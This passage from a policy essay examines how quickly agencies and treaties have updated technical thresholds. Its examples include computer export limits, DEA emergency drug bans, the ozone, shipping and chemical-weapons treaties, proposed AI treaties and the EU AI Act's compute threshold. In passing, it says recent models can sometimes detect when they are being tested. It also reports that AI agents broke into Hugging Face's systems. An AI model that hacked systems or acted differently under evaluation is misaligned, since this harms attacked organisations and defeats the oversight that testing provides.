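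Replacing the measure took far longer than changing the number. By the end of 1995, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By early 2001, GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank had all called for abolishing it, and Clinton had in effect called for the same. The Commerce Secretary wrote in 2002 that abolishing it would require a new statute. But in 2006 the administration replaced it by regulation, after reporting to Congress under the 1998 act. The text of that act still refers to MTOPS.

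The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the replacement formula, which counted only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplied a machine's speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it did not. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. This let officials concentrate on specialised machines, which were harder to copy. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found that the report to Congress did not fully meet the act's three requirements.

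The United States had acted quickly but alone. In January 2002 the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. State Department officials worried that the American increase would make it harder to agree on other controls. Updates made through the group took longer. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, one increase that members agreed to in December 2009 did not reach Congress until February 2011.

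### Temporary bans on new drugs

Each change to the MTOPS threshold relaxed the rule, as the companies subject to it wanted. Tightening a rule quickly is a harder test of an agency, and the DEA has been doing so to cover new drugs since the 1980s.

In the 1970s and 1980s, underground chemists began selling synthetic alternatives to controlled drugs, according to the Department of Justice. The Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Drugs* explains that chemists make these by slightly altering an illegal molecule so that existing law does not cover the result. The ordinary procedure for adding a new substance to the list of controlled drugs requires officials to consider eight factors and obtain a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, but Congress added a faster procedure in 1984.

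Under the shortcut, the attorney general can control a substance temporarily if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) notes that the attorney general has passed this power to the head of DEA. Drug Policy Facts lists the three of the eight factors that still apply: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. DEA must publish a notice and wait at least 30 days before it issues an order. The order lasts two years and can be extended for a year if DEA has started proceedings to control the drug permanently. A temporary order can only put a substance in Schedule I, the most restrictive category.

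Few people can stop a temporary order. DEA cannot use the shortcut on an approved medicine, and it has to consult the health department, which seldom has much reason to object. Before recent notices on three drugs, for example, the department confirmed that nobody was seeking approval for them and said it had no objection, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Nobody can challenge a temporary order directly in court, although the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can contest it in a criminal trial. Public protest has worked at least once. In 2016 DEA withdrew a notice about two compounds in kratom, a plant many Americans took for pain, after users and members of Congress objected.

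The public part of the procedure is quick. In June 2018 the DEA announced that it intended to control N-ethylpentylone, a synthetic stimulant, and it issued the order on 31 August (DEA, 2018). But the agency linked the drug to 151 overdose deaths going back to 2015, so about three years passed between the first of those deaths and the ban. For a group of synthetic cannabinoids, the health department sent its letter on 7 March 2022, and the DEA published its notice on 4 April 2023 (DEA, 2023). Two cases are too few to establish a typical interval, but in both, most of the known delay came before the notice, as it did with the EPA's rules.

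Some of that delay comes from the legal test. DEA has to show a pattern of abuse, and its evidence consists of seizures, poisonings and deaths. A faster agency under the same statute would still have to wait for some of these to happen.

### From single drugs to a whole class

Chemists could get around bans on individual drugs by making new variants. Between 2015 and early 2018, DEA issued eight temporary orders covering seventeen relatives of fentanyl, an opioid that is lethal in very small amounts. DEA acknowledged in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* that this was not completely effective, because new variants kept appearing. If a chemist can produce a variant in a few months and the agency needs a year or more to ban it, the chemist will stay ahead even if the agency makes no mistakes.

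On 6 February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned the whole class. The order covered any substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, including substances that nobody had yet made. This removed the incentive to make small alterations. But the ban also covered untested compounds, some of which may be harmless or medically useful, and Schedule I makes them harder to study.

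The order had a two-year limit, and Congress extended it by a statute that became law on 6 February 2020, the day the limit ran out. Congress then extended it several more times. The Federal Register (2024) records an extension to the end of 2024, and the last one ran to 30 September 2025, according to Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*. Meanwhile, DEA kept listing individual fentanyl variants that the class-wide ban already covered, possibly in case Congress let the ban lapse. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025, in the HALT Fentanyl Act.

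The ban was therefore in force for almost seven and a half years before Congress settled the matter. This supports using an agency's powers to fill a gap while legislators catch up. The expiry date made Congress vote on a policy it might otherwise have ignored, but for five years Congress voted only to extend the deadline.

### Why these updates were quick

Both powers were narrow. The president could change a number, and DEA can add substances to a list. The final text of California's SB 1047 was similarly narrow. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that from 2027 a state agency could have reset the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost condition. Weil and colleagues' complaint that the bill could not be updated therefore seems too strong. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was broader, because it let the Commerce Department define a "set of technical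 conditions".

Congress had also set the procedure in advance. Officials knew whom to consult, what they had to show and how long they had to wait, and they could skip most of the steps that make an ordinary rule take years. An AI statute could set out a similar procedure.

Mistakes also did not have to last long. A drug order expires unless somebody acts. The computer thresholds had no expiry date, but they were reviewed every six months, so nobody expected one to last. Legislators could put a time limit on an AI threshold too, though two years would be a long time for one.

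Finally, officials could point to an observable change. Companies announced new processors with known speeds. Laboratories could identify a new drug from its structure, and coroners counted the deaths. Officials regulating frontier AI would have only some of this evidence. Developers can measure training compute and estimate it before training starts, but compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. To justify lowering a threshold, officials would need evidence that smaller models had become dangerous. Capability tests could provide some, but recent models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. An AI agency that waited for a record of harm, as DEA does, would act too late to prevent the disasters that frontier rules are meant to address.

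The agencies also had little organised opposition. Computer exporters lobbied for higher limits, and underground chemists don't publicly oppose drug bans. When DEA tried to ban compounds that had a large and vocal group of users, it gave up within weeks. AI developers have money, lawyers and a legal business to protect. They would probably welcome a higher compute threshold and fight a lower one, so an agency with the power to change the threshold might be able to act quickly only when raising it.

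## Treaties that can change their technical rules quickly

The second premise of the pacing argument is that treaties, like statutes, are too slow for AI. This is true of ordinary treaty amendments. Governments have to negotiate the new text, and then each state has to ratify it, which means formally accepting it under its own constitution, often after a parliamentary vote. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a government that prefers the old rule can keep it by doing nothing.

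On 7 November 1991, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, agreed to write one of its committees, which tries to cut paperwork in ports, into the organisation's founding convention. According to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*, the change entered into force on 7 December 2008. Hardly anyone had reason to oppose this administrative change, but collecting the acceptances still took sixteen years. The convention is also easier to amend than most, because an amendment binds every member one year after two thirds of them accept it.

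Many treaties on technical subjects therefore have a second procedure for their limits and lists, which avoids ratification.

### Tightening a limit on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If the treaty already lists a chemical, the parties can change the limit on it through a procedure called adjustment.

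The parties to the *Montreal Protocol* review their controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Any proposal to adjust a limit must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. They must try for consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. That majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, which UNEP reproduces, replaced that condition with a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting, so neither group can impose a limit on the other. A new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN sends out formal notice.

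On 7 December 1995, at a meeting in Vienna, the parties tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that industry was using to replace more damaging ones. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* made the change by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the cap. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the new figure took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote. The first adjustments, from June 1990, had also taken about eight months.

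The parties can also adjust the weights that convert a tonne of each chemical into a common unit of ozone damage, so they can correct the measure as well as the limit. American officials took a decade to do the same for computer exports. But adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

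An AI treaty with the same division could quickly lower a limit on training compute. But if the treaty did not already cover the computation a model uses to answer questions, states would have to ratify an amendment to add it.

### Silence as consent in shipping

Older shipping conventions required a set share of the parties, often two thirds, to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO says this led to long delays, so it devised tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first.

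Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, for example, a committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority. According to the text on i-law, the amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if two thirds of the governments voting choose one. It fails if more than a third of the governments object in that time, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect for every government except those that objected. Changes to the convention's main articles or its chapter of general provisions still need express acceptance by two thirds of the governments.

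The convention on pollution from ships, MARPOL, has a similar procedure. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) puts the minimum time from adoption to entry into force at 16 months. In spring 2026 the responsible committee adopted stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. The amendment is due to enter into force on 1 September 2027, and ships will have another year before they must burn low-sulphur fuel there, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

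The committee could have adopted the Atlantic rule six months earlier. But officials had bundled it with a far more contentious amendment, the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed it. When talks on the framework stopped in October 2025, the Atlantic rule had to wait too.

At those talks, some states proposed that the framework take effect only if governments expressly accepted it. BIMCO, an association of shipowners, explains that this would have left the framework's start date uncertain, and that some requirements might have become retroactive because the draft contained fixed dates. Delegates never voted on the proposal. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.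 WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reported that the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge.

Member states postponed the decision again on 4 December 2026, and talks will continue in 2027, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). By then several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL, an objection that Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported as a new obstacle. IMO's legal staff had advised, however, that the parties could include such payments if they chose.

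Tacit acceptance shortens the wait after states adopt a rule but does not make them more willing to adopt it. It may even make some governments more cautious, because they can no longer vote for a rule and leave the real decision to their parliaments. States that agreed to update "technical" AI limits this way would probably have the same argument about the procedure the first time someone proposed an expensive change.

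### Adding Novichok to the chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also lists chemicals subject to declaration and inspection in three schedules, with the strictest controls on those in Schedule 1. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichoks during the Cold War, but none of the schedules named them.

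Any party can propose a change to a schedule. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. A council of 41 member states has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it, and the recommendation stands if no party objects within another 90 days. If any party objects, the conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change binds every party 180 days after formal notice, unless the states choose another date.

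The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia also submitted its own. The conference adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, after what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* called "months of wrangling". The changes took effect in June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

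This was the first time member states had updated the list, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019). The convention's fairly quick procedure for updating the list had produced no changes in 22 years, even though the Novichoks were older than the convention. The delay did less damage than it might have, because the general ban already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. The listing added duties to declare the agents and submit to inspection.

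The convention's main text is much harder to change. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, and if it passes, every state that voted in favour must still ratify it.

### Who decides, and how soon

All three treaties became faster by dropping ratification, but their member states still make the decisions. Expert panels advise the ozone parties, and the OPCW's technical staff evaluate proposals. After the Novichok vote, the organisation's director-general only took note of the result and offered to help states carry it out, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

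Tucker's conditions for independent agencies therefore do not apply to them, though parliaments do give up some control, because a diplomat's vote or a government's silence can commit a country to a new limit that its legislature never debated. Voters can remove the government responsible, but the ozone and chemical procedures can also bind a country whose government voted against the limit.

If an AI compute threshold had taken as long to change as these rules did, it would have become outdated by the following factors, where *g* is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

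| Change | Months from formal proposal to entry into force | Too high by, if *g* = 3 | Too high by, if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment, 1995–96 | At least 14 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Novichok listing, 2018–20 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| North-East Atlantic limits, 2025–27 | 29 | 14 | 76 |

The Atlantic figure is counted from the committee's approval of the draft in April 2025. All three changes took less time than the average of just over four years for the significant American rules that GAO studied. But these are individual successes rather than averages, and none was as contentious as a limit on frontier AI would be. The committee also approved the Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, but states had still not adopted it 20 months later.

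A treaty limit also has to be written into national law, because the treaty binds governments, not companies. In the United States, Congress wrote the ozone controls into the Clean Air Act and told the Environmental Protection Agency to issue stricter regulations if the parties tightened the protocol's schedule. The agency still has to propose those regulations and take comments, but it has less to decide because the parties have already agreed on the limit. A fast treaty thus depends on delegation at home, since each adjustment would otherwise have to wait for a new statute.

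### How proposed AI treaties would change their limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a limit. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, which is equivalent to more than six years of algorithmic progress even if efficiency triples every year.

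Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft that borrows some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the draft would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. This is close to the ozone model because the states themselves would reconsider the threshold at regular meetings.

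The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, proposed a more centralised arrangement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A technical body would test models trained within these limits and use the results to judge whether to change the thresholds.

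Its head, the director-general, could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China. It could add members later, and every member would have a veto.

Suppose the director-general learns of a more efficient training method and lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If an American or Chinese company is about to start a run of 5 × 10²³, its government can refuse to approve the change, and the old limit returns on day 31. Under tacit acceptance, the new limit would stay unless enough states objected. If the council had only two members, the drafters could require both to object before the change lapsed, so that neither could restore the old limit alone. But the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty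 that took away their vetoes, and Scher and colleagues think no agreement could work without both countries.

The director-general's power goes further than anything in the ozone, shipping or chemical treaties, because one official could bind states before any of them had voted. It resembles the DEA's power to ban drugs temporarily, but its rules would expire much sooner. It would be useful after a sudden discovery, since even the fastest procedure in the older treaties takes more than a year. For gradual algorithmic progress, which states can anticipate, a yearly vote by the members would probably be enough.

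Countries outside the council would have no vote on the limits, though the council could invite them to its debates and they could complain about how others were applying the agreement. They would also gain little by leaving, because the draft would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement and let members use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against any state trying to build superintelligence.

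Arms control treaties have usually made it easier to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites several of them, including the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice. A government might accept quick updates to the rules more readily if it knew it could withdraw. But if a leading AI power withdrew, the limit would no longer apply to some of the most important developers.

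### Agreement and inspection

The ozone parties had already agreed to reduce certain chemicals when they used adjustments to decide how fast. AI has no comparable agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to stop AI development, and that the political will for their treaty did not exist. Revising a threshold once a year will not settle the differences between a government that wants more capable AI and one that wants to prevent it, and the two may not even agree on whether the threshold should go up or down.

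AI is easier to inspect than this might suggest. A few companies make most of the advanced chips, much as a limited number of plants made the ozone-depleting chemicals. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that sites with 100,000 are hard to hide. They expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

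Their draft would allow groups of up to 16 such chips outside monitored sites. At that size, a secret training run could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, after two years fewer than two chips could do the work of the original 16. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. Tightening an ozone limit does not usually create this problem, because inspectors can keep checking the same factories.

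This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Such research leaves much less to inspect than a chemical plant does, so members would have to rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Even for chemical weapons, inspections of declared sites did not prevent the Salisbury attack.

Scher and colleagues also describe reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. States could first agree to report large training runs to one another, then lower the reporting threshold each year by a vote like the one in the ozone treaty. This would require less agreement about the goal than the full treaty, and states could check some of the reports against what they knew about large data centres. But reporting would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

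## The European Union's power to change its AI threshold

The European Union's AI Act contains almost exactly the power that the pacing argument supports. Legislators wrote a compute threshold into the Act and told the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change it as the technology changed, which the Commission can do without a new law. By July 2025, governments and prominent scientists were asking the Commission to use that power.

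The Commission is a political executive, not a specialised agency. National governments nominate its members, and the European Parliament approves them and can dismiss them as a group. The AI Office, which supervises developers, is part of the Commission. The Act can therefore show whether delegation leads to quick updates, but it has little bearing on whether an agency should be independent.

### What the Commission may change

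Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

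A developer can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof, and officials consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Officials can therefore correct mistakes in both directions case by case.

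Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article's two examples of changes that might require an amendment are algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it.

The definition of high-impact capabilities seems to favour raising the threshold, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. But it doesn't make clear whether a model stops posing systemic risk once better models overtake it. Negotiators settled on the threshold in December 2023. Three years later, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to track a fixed level of danger if algorithms improved threefold a year, or rise to about 10²⁷ FLOP to cover only the newest models.

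To change the threshold, the Commission drafts a delegated act, consults experts from the member states, and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, have three months to object under Article 97. Either body can extend the period by another three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority, so France and Germany could not block a change by themselves. If neither body objects, the new threshold takes effect.

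Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Otherwise it lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless one of them objects.

If officials took a month to consider the comments, they could change the threshold about five months after publishing a draft, or eight months if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. This is much faster than the American procedures that GAO studied, and faster than an adjustment under the ozone treaty.

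The word "shall" in Article 51(3) requires as well as allows the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, but the Commission judges when that is. A 2012 law gave the Commission a firmer instruction, requiring it to adopt criteria by December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a similar case about the AI threshold would be much harder to win.

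Some papers overlook this power. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) wrote that the threshold was in the final text "without provisions to update or revisit it". They suggested that legislators could have provided for adjustments as algorithms improved, but Article 51(3) already does this. A better criticism is that Article 51(3) does not require the Commission to review the threshold by a particular date.

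### A review without a result

The Commission first had to explain how the existing rules worked. In April 2025 it consulted on guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. According to the consultation paper, which Open Future (2025) republished, the Commission expected to publish the guidelines and a code of practice in May or June. Both came out in July, a few weeks before developers' duties took effect on 2 August.

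The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on counting training compute and a section on their own review. They also set a lower threshold that helps developers decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission suggested 10²² FLOP in April and chose 10²³ in July. It could make this change quickly because the threshold was in guidelines, which do not bind the courts. It could not change the 10²⁵ threshold this way because that threshold is in the Act.

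The rules for counting compute can still change which models are above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission not to count compute that developers use to generate artificial training data. It also objected to adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. If a developer trained a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and a small company adapted it using 2 × 10²³, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁵, and the small company would take on duties that the original developer did not have.

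That paper also called on the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, ideally before August 2025. At the end of July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has long warned about the technology's dangers, supported a revision.

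If the Commission had published a draft the day after that meeting, a new threshold could have taken effect by mid-February 2026, or by mid-May with an extension. But in February the review was still pending. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines, were at the top of the list. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

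Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. He added that developers would probably release tens of models above the threshold in the coming months.

By December 2026, more than sixteen months after MLex reported plans for an update, the threshold was apparently still the one negotiators had agreed in 2023. In late November, the *Article 51* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act still gave 10²⁵ FLOP. That text included amendments up to 27 July, and no later change appears to have taken effect.

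### Which models a new number would release

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only four of them were public when negotiators reached their agreement on 9 December 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The other 29 followed within about a year and a half. The list ends in mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 must be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

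These counts are approximate because developers often do not disclose training compute. Epoch estimates it for many models from their benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models may be above the threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell which models the law covers, and the Commission depends on developers to notify it. The guidelines may require them to do so before training has finished.

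Epoch estimates the compute used for 25 of the 33 models on the list. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶ FLOP as proposed, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 among those 25 would be above it. The 23 below it would include GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 would probably be below it too, since OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but it would have to prove that they were as capable as the models above the threshold.

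A smaller increase would be enough to exclude European developers' models. The only models from an EU company on Epoch's list are two from the French developer Mistral, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would exclude both and still cover 11 of the 25 models. But Mistral's later models may well be larger and might soon exceed that threshold too.

Even the current threshold probably excludes OpenAI's small reasoning models. Epoch thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all below 10²⁵ FLOP, so officials who wanted to cover them would have to designate them individually.

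The 33 models also came from only twelve developers. A developer can use much of the same safety process for each of its models, so supervising all 33 isn't 33 times the work of supervising one. The growing number of models is therefore a weaker reason to raise the threshold in Europe than it seems.

### Eight months for an amending law

The legislature amended the Act while the Commission was considering one number. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* dates the agreement on new deadlines to 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, according to a Council of the EU note. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July. The process took about eight months, compared with 37 for the original Act.

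The main change postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses people for credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to systems built into products such as medical devices, machinery and toys from 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties of general-purpose model developers stayed on schedule.

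Legislators postponed these rules for high-risk systems largely because technical standards were late. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, explained that the Act defines outcomes in very broad terms and relies on the standards to give companies a clear list of steps. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is also legally presumed to comply.

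According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead pointed developers to the code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of compliance as a standard.

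That first standard took 41 months from the request, four months longer than the Act took from proposal to approval. The comparison is a little unfair, since the standards bodies started work before legislators had agreed on the text. But it is still some evidence against the pacing argument's assumption that technical experts can write details faster than legislators can pass laws. The experts' work was late, and legislators had to change the law to allow for the delay.

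Postponing duties was also unusually easy to agree on, because nobody had to decide what a safe recruitment system looked like. Companies gained time, and supporters of the Act kept its requirements, though with a delay. Doing nothing would have been unattractive to both, because the rules would have applied in August without the standards that companies needed. The August deadline also forced a decision, but the new dates became law only six days before it.

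A proposal to lower the compute threshold would have no such advantages. It would impose costs on particular companies, and if legislators failed to agree, the old threshold would remain in force. The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence that the EU could pass new frontier AI duties in eight months.

The Omnibus did more than delay rules, however. It banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, effective 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems and strengthened its powers of investigation. Legislators can evidently write new prohibitions and powers within eight months if they agree on them.

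The Council of the EU (2026) circulated a compromise text that would give the Commission a new delegated power to limit the AI Act's requirements where it finds that other product laws already give equivalent protection. So legislators were still willing to delegate, although the Commission had not used its power over the compute threshold.

The legislators did not change that threshold themselves, even though they were amending the Act. Bertuzzi had reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. Legislators may have assumed that the Commission would deal with it by delegated act. If so, the Commission's power to change the threshold made an update less likely that summer, because each body could leave the job to the other.

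### Possible reasons for the delay

The Commission may have been short of staff because the AI Office had to prepare to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and allow it to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and others reported. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission would carry out evaluations, choose independent experts and protect companies' rights before fining them.

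It makes sense to do this work before adjusting a threshold, because even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if nobody can enforce the duties attached to it. But changing one number takes much less work than writing rules on inspections and fines. A staff shortage could explain a delay of some months, though it is a weaker explanation after more than a year, especially for an item on the priority list.

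The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and monitoring. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data, duties that do not depend on the 10²⁵ threshold.

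The safety requests were prompted by an attack in July, when AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that an association of smaller technology companies criticised Europe's "silence" about the attack. The Commission later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. An executive body can apparently act fast after a visible incident, but an outdated threshold rarely causes such an incident.

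Scientific uncertainty explains the unchanged threshold better than a lack of staff does. To choose a new number, officials need to know what models at each level of compute can do. The Commission was still building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models in September 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously, and some models are more capable than others trained with more compute.

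Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to the threshold, which could help with small but capable models, but benchmarks are difficult to use this way. The industry paper from 2025 calls direct tests of capability the best measure, but says benchmarks alone cannot give companies legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and researchers keep replacing the tests. It therefore accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now. A company would also have to know before training a model whether the law will cover it, and a benchmark can only be run afterwards.

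Legal certainty is also a reason for caution about changing the threshold. A developer may spend months training a model and might have to notify the Commission before it finishes. If officials lowered the threshold during that time, the developer could face duties it had not planned for. Officials could avoid most of this problem by announcing a change well in advance or exempting training runs already under way. Raising the threshold would only remove duties, so legal certainty is a poor reason not to raise it.

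Lobbying may have played a part, but its effect is hard to determine. France, Germany and at least some companies wanted a higher threshold and would have raised it if they had controlled the decision. But Soares reports that researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its enforcement powers "with confidence and resolve". Raising the threshold just as enforcement began could have looked like a retreat. Lowering it might have provoked the United States, where President Trump was already threatening consequences over a European fine on Google.

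Because there were strong objections to both raising and lowering the threshold, leaving it unchanged was probably the easiest course. Unlike the agency in Callander and Krehbiel's model, an executive that has to answer to both sides can end up as deadlocked as the legislature it was supposed to relieve.

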